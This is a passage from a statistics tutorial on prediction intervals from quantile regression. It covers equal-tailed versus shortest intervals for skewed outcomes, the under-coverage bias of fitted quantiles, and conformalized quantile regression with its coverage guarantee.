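The interval must also contain 90% of the probability, so Φ(b) − Φ(a) = 0.9, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving the two equations numerically gives a = −3.28 and b = 1.28. The shortest interval runs from 0.04 to 3.61, with levels near 0.0005 and 0.9005. Its width is 3.58, 28% less than the equal-tailed interval's width of 4.99.

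| β | Levels | Log-normal interval | Log-normal width | Width for a standard normal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.90 | 0 to 3.60 | 3.60 | infinite |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 and 0.9005 | 0.04 to 3.61 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.91 | 0.10 to 3.82 | 3.72 | 3.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.92 | 0.13 to 4.08 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.19 to 5.18 | 4.99 | 3.29 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 and 0.99 | 0.26 to 10.24 | 9.98 | 3.67 |

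For a normal outcome, the equal-tailed and shortest intervals are both −1.64 to 1.64. The pair that gives the shortest log-normal interval would make the normal interval 39% wider than necessary. An asymmetric pair in the wrong direction widens the interval even more. At β = 0.09, the log-normal interval is twice as wide as the equal-tailed one.

The saving also depends on the nominal level. For the standard log-normal, the shortest interval is 37% narrower than the equal-tailed one at a level of 50%, but only 22% narrower at 99%. With heavier tails, the saving doesn't shrink like this. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (Wang, 2026) studies outcomes for which the value exceeded with probability s grows in proportion to s^(−ξ) as s shrinks. If the lower tail is much lighter, the shortest interval leaves almost all of α above its upper bound, while the equal-tailed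 interval leaves only α/2 there. Halving the probability above the upper bound multiplies that bound by 2^ξ, so at high levels the equal-tailed interval is about 2^ξ times as long as the shortest one, or twice as long when ξ = 1.

### What the narrower interval gives up

Outcomes land above the shortest 90% log-normal interval 9.95% of the time and below it 0.05% of the time. A reader who assumes equal tails would put the chance of an outcome above the interval's upper end, 3.61, at 5%, about half the true figure.

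Wang found the same pattern in two real data sets: the total claims on 24,944 French motor insurance policies, and the final sizes of 72,685 American wildfires, which had a median of 0.35 acres and a 99.9th percentile of 22,957 acres. Wang chose β to minimise the average fitted width, using data kept separate from the data for fitting and for the final correction. At a level of 95%, the insurance intervals were typically 40% shorter than equal-tailed ones. About 4.9% of claims fell above these shorter intervals and 0.02% below, whereas the equal-tailed intervals missed about 2.5% on each side.

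The wildfire intervals were 58% shorter, and all the recorded misses were above them. Part of the difference arose because the equal-tailed wildfire intervals had extra coverage, containing 97.7% of outcomes compared with 95.4% for the shorter ones. For insurance claims, both methods covered close to 95%, so the 40% reduction is a fairer measure of how much the choice of β can shorten intervals.

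The lower bound of the shortest log-normal interval is the 0.0005 quantile, which is almost impossible to estimate from data because a sample of 1,000 contains, on average, half an observation below it. Correcting the interval on held-out data has the same problem. Wang shows that when each bound is corrected separately with m held-out cases, a finite bound cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(m+1) on its side. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.0005 therefore takes about 2,000 held-out cases.

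A log-normal outcome cannot fall below zero, so the analyst can set the lower bound to 0 instead of estimating it, and fit only the 0.90 quantile. This interval is less than 1% wider than the shortest 90% interval. If the outcome has no known minimum, a moderate β works well instead. In the table, β = 0.01 keeps about nine tenths of the reduction in width, and a sample of 1,000 has about 10 observations below that quantile, compared with an average of 0.5 below the lower bound of the shortest interval.

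The upper bound, however, becomes easier to estimate. For 1,000 log-normal observations, the large-sample formula for the variance of a quantile gives a standard error of about 0.35 at the 0.95 quantile and 0.20 at the 0.9005 quantile. An asymmetric pair that excludes more of a long tail therefore puts the harder-to-estimate bound where there are more data.

These calculations assume that the analyst already knows the best β. Estimating it adds another error, as Liu and colleagues showed in a simulation. They drew 500 values from a known distribution and took the shortest interval that held 95% of them, repeating this 20,000 times for each distribution. The intervals tended to be too short and had the lowest coverage of the methods compared. A search for the narrowest interval favours places where the draws lie close together by chance. Pouplin and colleagues expect the same bias when an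 analyst fits many quantiles and picks the narrowest pair, and algorithms that look for narrow pairs have to guard against it.

### Changing the scale

Analysts often fit a model to the logarithm of a skewed outcome and convert the bounds back. This is safe with fixed quantile levels because, for an increasing function g, Y ≤ q exactly when g(Y) ≤ g(q), so the τ quantile of g(Y) is g applied to the τ quantile of Y. For example, the 90% equal-tailed interval for the standard normal distribution runs from −1.64 to 1.64, and exponentiating these bounds gives 0.19 and 5.18, the bounds of the equal-tailed interval for the corresponding lognormal.

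The shortest interval does not stay the shortest after conversion. Taking logarithms of its bounds gives −3.28 to 1.28, which still contains 90% of outcomes but is far from the shortest on the log scale. Converting the shortest interval for the logarithm back to the original scale gives the equal-tailed interval, 0.19 to 5.18. This happens because the conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which changes the density at the two bounds by different factors. Askanazi and colleagues make the same point about squaring a positive outcome.

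An increasing transformation of the outcome, such as from dollars to log dollars, doesn't change the percentage of outcomes below or above the interval. An interval from the 0.02 quantile to the 0.92 quantile still has 2% below it and 8% above. A decreasing transformation, such as from minutes per kilometre to kilometres per hour, swaps the two percentages, so the same interval then has 8% below it and 2% above. An equal-tailed interval remains equal-tailed under both kinds of transformation.

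An analyst who wants a short interval must decide which scale to measure its width on. A shop that stocks units of a product should measure width in units, even if the model predicts the logarithm of the number of units. When people report a quantity on more than one scale, as they do with earthquake strength, there may be no good reason to prefer one, and using equal tails avoids having to choose.

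### Matching the pair to its use

The main argument for the shortest interval is the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) calls the shortest interval "particularly well-motivated" for this reason. Askanazi and colleagues arrive at it through a game in which the forecaster is penalised for width and an opponent decides how heavily to penalise any shortfall in coverage. Because the opponent's penalty has no upper limit, the forecaster's best move is to choose the shortest interval that meets the target exactly. But Askanazi and colleagues themselves call the penalty for undercoverage "unreasonably harsh", since an interval with 89.9% coverage counts as infinitely bad when the target is 90%.

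An equal-tailed interval is meant to have the outcome fall below it with probability α/2 and above it with probability α/2, for every set of inputs (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A reader who cares only about high values can therefore use the upper bound of an equal-tailed 90% interval as a limit that 95% of outcomes stay under. With a shortest interval, the reader would need to know β to work out that percentage.

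*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) describes the equal-tailed interval as the narrowest interval that has the right coverage and is equally likely to miss on either side. It can be wider than the shortest interval with the same coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting prefer equal tails because forecasters can be scored fairly on them, whereas for many classes of distributions no score reliably rewards forecasters for honestly reporting the shortest interval.

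The penalty for a miss can help decide which two quantiles to use. If the penalty per unit of miss is the same on both sides, the best interval has equal tails, however skewed the outcome is, as the calculation for the nominal level showed. The fixed penalty for any miss that Rice and colleagues considered leads instead to the shortest interval for its coverage, provided that the density has one peak. The shortest 90% log-normal interval has a density of 0.048 at both bounds, so it is best for someone to whom any miss is as bad as about 21 units of width (1/0.048).

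If misses on one side do more harm than misses on the other, the two quantile levels should be asymmetric, but they won't necessarily give the shortest interval. An insurer who fears large claims should allow fewer misses above the interval than below it. For example, penalties of 10 per unit below and 40 per unit above lead to the levels 0.10 and 0.975. Minimising the width would instead put nearly all the misses above, because claims have a long upper tail. Wang recommends leaving the tail probabilities alone when they are prescribed separately, and adjusting them for width only when the total miss probability is all that matters.

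The clearest case for an asymmetric pair is an outcome whose most likely values lie at or near a hard limit. The analyst can set one bound at the limit, which no outcome can pass, and use all of α on the other side. A waiting time has such a limit at 0, and the share of a factory's parts that pass inspection has one at 100%. This choice has no advantage if the outcome is usually far from the limit. For example, a person's height cannot be negative, but a lower bound of 0 would make the interval much wider than necessary.

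The choice also affects whether the interval contains the point forecast. As the nominal level falls towards zero, the equal-tailed interval shrinks towards the median, while the shortest interval shrinks towards the peak of the density. For the standard log-normal, the shortest 40% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.85, so a forecaster who published it alongside the median, which is 1, would have a point forecast outside the interval.

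### One pair for many cases

Regression adds a further difficulty, because each set of inputs has its own distribution and may have its own best β. A single pair works for every case if the distributions differ only in location and scale. Suppose that Y = μ(x) + σ(x)·e, where the distribution of the noise e does not depend on x. Then

W(β; x) = σ(x)·[Q_e(β+1−α) − Q_e(β)],

and the same β minimises the width for all x. A changing spread is therefore no obstacle to using one asymmetric pair, but a changing shape is.

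The log-normal family shows how much the best β can vary with the shape. The logarithm of the outcome still has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation, s, differs between cases:

| s | Best lower level at 90% | Best upper level | Saving in width over equal tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.926 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.910 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9005 | 28% |

Using the last pair for every case would make the intervals at s = 0.25 about 11% wider than equal tails would. When the skew is small, even the best β narrows the intervals only slightly, by 3% at s = 0.25.

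In *Distributional conformal prediction*, Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) let the lower quantile level, β, vary with the inputs. Their method estimates the whole conditional distribution, then finds the β between 0 and α that gives the narrowest interval for each case. In their illustration of 90% intervals, the best β is 0.05 for a symmetric distribution and 0.007 for a skewed one.

The test data were the hourly wages of 29,217 people in a 2012 American survey, with predictors such as education, experience and region. Intervals with a separate β for each person had an average width of 29.61, compared with 34.22 for the equal-tailed version of the same method. Both versions covered 90% of outcomes, and coverage varied slightly less from person to person when each had a separate β. The test therefore found no sign that the 13% reduction in width lowered coverage for particular groups.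 On daily stock returns, where the distributions are less skewed, the two versions gave intervals of similar width.

Equal tails require estimating only two quantiles per case. Choosing a separate β for each case is harder because it requires estimating enough quantiles to compare many possible pairs, including some far into the tails.

Using the same pair of quantile levels for every case works worst when cases are skewed in opposite directions. Suppose half of the cases have a standard log-normal outcome and the other half have its mirror image, with a long lower tail. The pair 0.0005 and 0.9005 gives an interval width of 3.58 in the first group and 26.4 in the second, or 15.0 on average. Equal tails give 4.99 in both groups, and no other shared pair has a lower average. Reducing the width to 3.58 in both groups requires a separate pair for each.

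Wang proves a more general version for two groups with equally heavy tails on opposite sides. At high nominal levels, using the same pair of quantile levels for both groups makes at least one group's interval at least 2^ξ times as long as necessary. With the equal-tailed pair, the factor for the worse group is exactly 2^ξ. In a simulation at 99% with ξ = 1, the equal-tailed pair made the worse group's intervals about twice as long as the shortest possible, while the most extreme pair that the held-out data allowed typically made them 279 times as long.

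Before choosing a pair, an analyst can check for skew by fitting the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles and comparing the distances from the median to the other two. For the standard log-normal, the upper distance is 4.18 and the lower is 0.81. If the upper distance is several times the lower one for nearly every case, using the same pair with a small β for all cases should give narrower intervals. If the longer side changes from case to case, equal tails are the safer common choice. A histogram of all the outcomes is not enough to check for skew. Pouplin and colleagues cite skewed histograms in popular data sets as a reason to doubt symmetry, but the inputs may explain much of that skew. For example, incomes might be skewed across a whole country but roughly symmetric among people with the same job and experience.

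## Fitting the quantiles and correcting their shortfall in coverage

Most kinds of regression model can estimate the two chosen quantiles, usually by minimising the pinball loss once at each level. The models behave differently in the tails, where there are few outcomes to fit.

A linear model fits a straight line for each bound, or a plane if there are several inputs. The line can rise above the largest outcome in the data, and it extends to inputs far outside the data, where nothing supports it. *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) compared linear models with several tree-based methods on five small data sets. Linear models with interaction terms did well at moderate levels, but forests usually had a lower pinball loss at extreme levels.

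A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts the training cases into small groups, called leaves, according to their inputs. An ordinary forest keeps only the mean outcome of each leaf, but Meinshausen's version keeps every outcome. For a new case, it finds the matching leaf in every tree and gives each training outcome a weight that reflects how often it shares a leaf with the new case. The estimated τ quantile is the smallest outcome at which the accumulated weight reaches τ.

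One forest therefore provides every quantile, and the quantiles are always in the right order. But a forest cannot put a bound beyond the largest or smallest outcome in the training data. In Meinshausen's tests, the coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 90% (fuel use in 51 American states) to 99% (the price of a Big Mac in 69 cities).

Standard forests choose splits that separate cases with different means. This works badly if an input changes the spread of the outcome but not its mean, because the forest then gives high weight to cases with quite different quantiles (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022, *Extremal Random Forests*). Generalized random forests, a later design, can instead choose splits that separate cases with different quantiles.

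Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The analyst usually trains a separate model for each level. An example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, combines models at levels 0.05 and 0.95 into a 90% interval, with at least nine training cases in each leaf. In a leaf with nine cases, the 0.95 quantile is the largest value, so a single outcome can move the upper bound a long way. Some boosting programs, such as XGBoost, use the second derivative of the loss. For the pinball loss, this derivative is zero wherever it exists, so these programs need a smoothed version of the loss.

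A single neural network trained on the sum of the two pinball losses can output both bounds. It can fit complicated patterns, but a large network can also fit the noise in the training outcomes, which leaves its bounds too close together for new data.

Whichever model the analyst chooses, a quantile with hardly any outcomes beyond it still requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Gnecco and colleagues estimate a moderate quantile first, at a level τ₀ such as 0.8, and extrapolate from it:

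q_τ(x) ≈ q_τ₀(x) + (σ(x)/ξ(x))·[((1−τ)/(1−τ₀))^(−ξ(x)) − 1].

The second term comes from the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of how far outcomes exceed a high threshold. The scale σ and the tail weight ξ may both depend on the inputs. With σ = 1 and ξ = 0.25, for example, the 0.995 quantile lies 6.1 above the 0.8 quantile. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) uses a related approach that models the largest value in each block of data. These methods are worth considering for a 99% interval but are rarely necessary for a 90% interval from a few thousand cases.

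### Bounds that cross

If the analyst fits the two quantiles separately, the lower bound can be above the upper one. Straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere. In the food-spending example, the 5% and 95% lines cross at an income of 166, but every household in the data earned more than that, so the bounds are in the right order for all of them. Crossing is more common when the two levels are close together, the sample is small or there are many inputs.

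Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, repair crossed quantiles by sorting them. For each case, they estimate the quantiles at evenly spaced levels, then assign the smallest estimate to the lowest level, the next smallest to the next level, and so on. With only two bounds, this means swapping them wherever they cross.

They prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantiles than the original, whatever method produced the estimates. Suppose the true bounds are 10 and 20, and the estimates are 17 for the lower bound and 14 for the upper. The errors are 7 and 6, and swapping the estimates reduces them to 4 and 3. Isotonic regression, an older method, replaces both estimates with their average, 15.5, which gives errors of 5.5 and 4.5 and an interval with no width.

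In a simulation modelled on the earnings of about 11,600 American men, sorting reduced the largest error along the curve by 2% to 14% and the average error by at most 3%. Sorting also doesn't make an interval wide enough. In the example above, the swapped interval runs from 14 to 17, while the true one runs from 10 to 20. Chernozhukov and colleagues regard crossing that would persist with unlimited data as a clear sign that the model is wrong, and recommend a more flexible one.

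### Why fitted intervals cover too little

Fitted intervals often cover less than they should even when the form of the model is correct. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out the size of the shortfall for a linear model with d inputs and n training cases. They assume that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are normally distributed, and that the noise has the same distribution for every case. If n and d are both large and d/n is small, the share of new outcomes at or below the fitted τ quantile, for τ above 0.5, is about

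τ − (τ − ½)·d/n.

With ten training cases per input, only 86% of new outcomes fall below a bound fitted at the 0.9 quantile. Classical theory doesn't predict this shortfall because it keeps the number of inputs, d, fixed while the number of training cases, n, grows, so d/n shrinks to zero.

The main cause is error in the estimated slopes. This error makes the bound too high for some cases and too low for others. Let q be the true quantile of the noise, F its cumulative distribution function and f its density, and let δ be the amount by which the slope errors move the bound for a particular case. The coverage for that case is

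F(q + δ) ≈ F(q) + f(q)·δ + ½·f′(q)·δ².

δ averages zero over all cases, so the middle term drops out. The last term remains because δ² is never negative. In the upper tail the density is usually falling, so f′(q) is negative and the errors reduce coverage on average, because raising a bound there adds fewer outcomes than lowering it by the same amount removes.

For example, the true 0.9 quantile of a standard normal outcome is 1.28. If the fitted bound is 0.5 too high for half of the cases and 0.5 too low for the other half, its coverage is 96.3% in the first half and 78.3% in the second. Overall coverage is 87.3%, below the intended 90%, even though the errors in the bound average to zero.

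The average of δ² is about (d/n)·τ(1−τ)/f², which is d times the variance of a sample quantile. The slope errors therefore change coverage by

½·f′·τ(1−τ)/f² · d/n.

The fit also gets the intercept slightly wrong, which can raise or lower coverage depending on the noise. Its effect is

[−½·f′·τ(1−τ)/f² − (τ − ½)]·d/n.

Adding the two effects cancels the terms that contain the density and leaves −(τ − ½)·d/n, so the shortfall doesn't depend on the distribution of the noise. For normal noise with τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, slope errors account for about 3.3 of the 4 percentage points lost, and the intercept for 0.7.

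Bai and colleagues also prove that small slope errors reduce coverage in a wider range of cases, including data whose spread varies with the inputs. For this result, they assume that the true quantile is linear, the inputs and noise are symmetric, the noise has a single peak, and the intercept is known.

### What this does to an interval

The lower bound has the same problem in reverse. A bound fitted at 0.05 has about 0.05 + 0.45·d/n of new outcomes below it. Subtracting the share below the lower bound from the share below the upper bound gives the coverage of the interval:

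(τU − τL)·(1 − d/n).

A 90% interval with n = 10d therefore covers about 81% of new outcomes. The formula is an approximation for small d/n and slightly overstates coverage here. Solving Bai and colleagues' full equations numerically for normal noise gives 79%.

An asymmetric pair of levels loses as much coverage as a symmetric pair, but it doesn't split the misses between the two sides as the analyst intended. At n = 10d, levels of 0.02 and 0.92 leave 6.8% of outcomes below the interval instead of 2%, and 12.2% above it instead of 8%.

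If there are far more input variables than training cases, the interval can have zero width. Bai and colleagues show that gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, then fits a linear model exactly through every training outcome. The fitted curve is the same for every τ, so the lower and upper bounds coincide. With symmetric noise, about half of new outcomes fall below the curve.

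### The shortfall on real data

Bai and colleagues also fitted a single upper bound at the 0.9 quantile to six real data sets, using linear models and neural networks with two hidden layers. The table gives the share of test outcomes at or below the bound, averaged over eight random splits of the data.

| Data set | Inputs | Training cases | Linear | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
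| Community crime | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| Bike sharing | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| School achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |

The linear models lost little coverage because most of these data sets have many cases per input. The crime data have only 16 cases per input, and the formula predicts 87.5% coverage for them, close to the 88.6% observed.

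The networks did much worse, especially the wide one. When Bai and colleagues trained only the wide network's last layer, leaving the earlier layers at their random starting values, its coverage on the crime data rose from 63.1% to 87.9%. The number of trained parameters therefore mattered more than the network's total size.

An equal-tailed 90% interval needs an upper bound at the 0.95 quantile instead of the 0.9 quantile. On the crime data, upper bounds fitted at 0.95 covered 93.8% of outcomes with the linear model, 86.2% with the narrow network and 74.4% with the wide one. If the lower bound misses as often as the upper, the wide network's "90%" interval contains only about 49% of outcomes.

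The formula can also overstate the shortfall. Bai and colleagues reduced the training data for medical panel 20 until d/n was 0.2, where the formula predicts 82% coverage for a bound at 0.9. The linear model's coverage was 87.2%. It was 87.0% when they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from a linear model, so a wrong model does not explain the gap between 82% and 87.2%. The formula may predict too low a coverage here because many of the 139 survey inputs overlap, which leaves the model with fewer than d separate inputs.

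### Correcting the level with a formula

If a bound fitted at τ covers too little, the analyst can fit it at a more extreme level, t, chosen so that its actual coverage is τ. By the approximation above, t must satisfy

t − (t − ½)·d/n = τ.

Collecting the terms in t gives t·(1 − d/n) = τ − d/(2n), and therefore

t = (τ − d/(2n)) / (1 − d/n).

For τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, the corrected level is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. Bai and colleagues' full equations for normal noise give a coverage of 89.2% at that level, so the correction removes most of the shortfall.

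Gibbs and colleagues print a different version of the formula, with 1 − d/(2n) in the denominator. This appears to be a slip, because it lowers the level instead of raising it. In the same example it gives 0.895, which would reduce coverage from 86% to about 85.5%. The slip doesn't affect their results, since their method finds the level by search.

For an equal-tailed 90% interval, the correct formula gives these levels:

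| d/n | Coverage without correction | Corrected lower level | Corrected upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| 0.02 | 88.2% | 0.041 | 0.959 |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 0.026 | 0.974 |
| 0.10 | 81.0% | 0 | 1 |

At d/n = 0.10 the formula gives levels of 0 and 1, which are useless because the pinball loss there no longer penalises a bound for being too far out. The formula also depends on d, the number of inputs, which has no obvious equivalent for a boosted model or a neural network.

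### Choosing the level by leaving cases out

Gibbs and colleagues estimate the right level from the training data. For each candidate level, they leave out one case, fit the quantile to the others, and check whether the left-out outcome is at or below the fitted bound. Repeating this for every case gives the leave-one-out coverage. They choose the level at which this coverage is closest to τ. In practice the coverage rises with the level, so they can find the best level quickly by repeatedly halving the range of candidate levels.

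Doing this directly requires n separate fits for every candidate level. Gibbs and colleagues found how to get all n results from a single fit using the dual variables of the minimisation problem. Each training case i has one dual variable, ηᵢ, which measures how strongly the case pulls the fitted bound up or down. It equals τ for a case above the bound and −(1−τ) for a case below. For the few cases exactly on the bound, it lies between these values, and standard fitting programs can compute it along with the coefficients.

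If ηᵢ is positive, leaving out case i would lower the bound, and its outcome would lie above the new bound. If ηᵢ is negative, the left-out outcome would lie below the bound. The leave-one-out coverage is therefore the share of cases for which ηᵢ is zero or less.

For the values 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 from the earlier example, the fitted quantile at τ = 0.7 is 6. The values below it (2, 3 and 4) each have a dual variable of −0.3, and the value above it (20) has a dual variable of 0.7. The dual variables add up to zero in a model with an unpenalised intercept, so the dual variable for 6 must be 0.2. Three of the five dual variables are negative, which gives a leave-one-out coverage of 60%.

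Fitting the quantile five times, leaving out a different value each time, gives the same answer. If either the 6 or the 20 is left out, the 0.7 quantile of the remaining values is 4, and the left-out value is above it. If the 2, the 3 or the 4 is left out, the quantile stays at 6, and the left-out value is below it. When the quantile is fitted to all five values, four of them are at or below it, so checking coverage on the training data would give 80%.

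Gibbs and colleagues prove that the signs match the leave-one-out results exactly for continuous outcomes if the analyst breaks ties by adding a tiny amount of noise to the inputs or a tiny penalty on the coefficients. On real data, they found the shortcut worked without either.

### When a more extreme level is not enough

In simulations of a single upper bound with a 90% coverage target, the search restored coverage as long as d/n was at most about 0.1. With more inputs, even a bound fitted at a level just below 1 covered too few outcomes.

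At a level that close to 1, the fitted plane touches d + 1 training cases and passes above all the others. If we refit without one of the cases it touches, the plane usually drops below that case. The share of new outcomes above the plane is therefore close to d/n, and no choice of level can reduce it much further. For normal noise, Bai and colleagues' equations give a maximum coverage of about 91% at d/n = 0.1 and 83% at d/n = 0.2.

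An equal-tailed 90% interval reaches this limit sooner because each bound needs 95% coverage. By the same equations, changing the levels can correct the shortfall only if d/n is at most about 0.05, which means at least about 20 training cases per input.

For larger values of d/n, Gibbs and colleagues add a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared slopes, to the pinball loss. The penalty shrinks the slopes towards zero and makes them vary less from sample to sample. This reduces the errors that lower coverage, so a usable level can again give the target coverage.

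Several combinations of λ and level usually give the right leave-one-out coverage. To choose between them, Gibbs and colleagues use the multiaccuracy error, which measures whether misses are related to the inputs. For input j, it is the average of

Xᵢⱼ·(Cᵢ − τ)

over all cases, divided by the average size of Xᵢⱼ. Here Cᵢ is 1 if the bound covers case i and 0 if it does not. The overall error is the largest absolute value for any input. If an input is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, its error is simply the group's coverage minus the target. The measure is therefore a limited check of conditional coverage, and it can miss groups that the inputs do not describe directly.

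The analyst could also leave the level at τ and increase only λ until coverage is right. In the simulations, this tended to shrink the slopes too much, and adjusting both the level and λ gave more accurate coefficients at every d/n.

### Shifting the bound or thresholding the dual variables

Gibbs and colleagues' second method moves the bound up or down by a constant, as conformalized quantile regression (CQR) does. CQR reserves part of the data to choose the constant. Gibbs and colleagues instead fix the intercept at a trial value c, fit only the slopes, and choose the c that gives the best leave-one-out coverage, so they can use all of the data for the fit.

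This method also fails without regularisation when there are many inputs. In a simulation that allowed c to range from −10 to 10, the search almost always chose 10 once d/n reached 0.3, and coverage was still too low. Larger values of c made no difference, because the fitted slopes changed to offset them. The final version therefore chooses c and λ together, as in the level method.

Gibbs and colleagues' third method uses the dual variables to set the bound directly. It adds the new case to the training data with a trial outcome y and refits the model. As y rises, the new case's dual variable rises from −(1−τ) towards τ. The upper bound is the largest y at which this dual variable is at or below a threshold. Gibbs and colleagues set the threshold to the τ quantile of the training cases' dual variables, so that a share of about τ of new cases should fall below the bound.

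An earlier version of this method drew a random threshold for each prediction. This guaranteed exact coverage on average, but the bounds depended heavily on the draw. In a simulation with 40 inputs and 200 cases, the average bound varied by a factor of almost 2.5 across thresholds, and the miss rate ranged from half to twice the target. A fixed threshold removes this variation, but each prediction still takes far more computation than with the other two methods, which need only the fitted coefficients.

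### How the corrections compare

Gibbs and colleagues tested all three methods on two real data sets. One covers violent crime rates in American communities, with up to 99 inputs and 400 training cases. The other covers how many times people shared news articles online, with up to 55 inputs and 200 training cases. They made equal-tailed 90% intervals with a linear model and repeated each test on 20 random splits with randomly chosen inputs.

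| Method | Coverage | Width | Multiaccuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected quantile regression | Too low, and worse with more inputs | Not comparable, because coverage is too low | High |
| CQR, with 25% of the data held out | Close to 90% | Wider than the level and shift methods | High |
| Random dual threshold | Close to 90% | Widest, up to twice the level method | Lowest |
| Fixed dual threshold | Close to 90% | Wider than the level and shift methods | Nearly the same as the random threshold |
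| Adjusted level with ridge | Close to 90% | Among the narrowest | Moderate |
| Shift with ridge | Close to 90% | Among the narrowest | Moderate |

The choice depends mainly on whether narrow intervals or uniform coverage matters more. The level and shift methods gave the narrowest intervals, but ridge regularisation shrinks the slopes, which makes misses more closely related to the inputs. Both methods still had much lower multiaccuracy errors than CQR or uncorrected quantile regression, partly because Gibbs and colleagues chose λ to minimise a leave-one-out estimate of the same error. The fixed dual threshold is better if coverage must be similar across groups that the inputs identify and the extra width and computation are acceptable.

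These training sets were small, with up to about a quarter as many inputs as cases, which makes holding out data especially harmful. With hundreds of cases per input, a linear fit loses so little coverage that the choice of correction hardly matters.

The theory behind the three methods also covers fewer cases than the tests. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the coverage estimates become accurate as n and d grow together, for linear models with normally distributed inputs. The proofs don't cover neural networks, which had the largest shortfalls in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The shortcut through the dual variables requires a convex fitting problem, and training a neural network is not convex. An analyst who uses a network therefore has to hold out data or refit the model many times to measure the shortfall.

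## Correcting the interval with held-out data

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) measures how far the fitted bounds miss on data kept out of the fit, then moves both bounds by a single amount. It works with any model, including a neural network. Romano and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a calibration set of m cases.
2. Fit the lower bound L(x) and the upper bound U(x) on the training part alone.
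3. For each calibration case, compute a score, S = max(L(x) − Y, Y − U(x)).
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1−α)(m+1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the correction, c.
5. For a new case, report the interval from L(x) − c to U(x) + c.

The score is the distance both bounds must move outwards for the interval to just reach the outcome. Suppose a fitted interval runs from 300 to 420. An outcome of 435 has a score of 15, the larger of 300 − 435 and 435 − 420. An outcome of 400 has a score of −20, because the interval would still contain it if both bounds moved inwards by 20.

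With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the correction is the 90th smallest score. If the fitted intervals contain only 84 of the 99 outcomes, 84 scores are zero or less, and the 90th smallest is positive. If that score is 12, the interval from 300 to 420 widens by 12 at each end, to 288 to 432.

If the fitted intervals contain 95 of the 99 outcomes, they are probably too wide, and the 90th smallest score is negative. A correction of −8 narrows the same interval to 308 to 412. It would also make the bounds of any fitted interval less than 16 wide cross, leaving that interval empty. In both examples, the corrected intervals contain 90 of the 99 calibration outcomes.

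### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A trend breaks exchangeability, so forecasters update the correction over time when a series has one.

Treat the fitted bounds as fixed. The m calibration scores and the new case's score are then exchangeable too. The corrected interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. If no scores are tied, this happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all m + 1. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1, so

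P(L(X) − c ≤ Y ≤ U(X) + c) = k/(m+1) ≥ 1−α.

If there are no ties, rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(m+1), where m is the number of held-out cases. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the coverage is exactly 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The "+1" in the formula for k accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration cases, the 90th smallest score would give a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula instead gives k = 91 and a coverage of 90.1%.

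If the calibration set is very small, k is larger than m and no score has that rank. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the usual convention of adding an infinite score to the list, which makes the interval the whole number line. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration cases at a level of 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

The proof doesn't require accurate bounds, but better bounds make the intervals narrower. Romano and colleagues compared 90% intervals on 11 data sets, with 20 random splits of each. CQR intervals had an average width of 1.40, whether the bounds came from forests or neural networks. The best band of constant width around a mean forecast averaged 2.20, and the best band scaled by an estimate of the local error averaged 1.79. All three kinds of interval covered about 90% of outcomes.

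### What the guarantee does not cover

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An interval built with one particular calibration set has its own long-run coverage, which may be above or below the target. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this realised coverage from the average that the theorem guarantees.

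For continuous scores, realised coverage follows a beta distribution with mean p = k/(m+1) and standard deviation √(p(1−p)/(m+2)). With 99 calibration cases and p = 0.9, the standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points, so a "90%" interval could easily cover 87% or 93% of new outcomes. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

CQR doesn't guarantee conditional coverage either. It adds the same amount to every interval, so it can't fix bounds that are too narrow for some cases and too wide for others.

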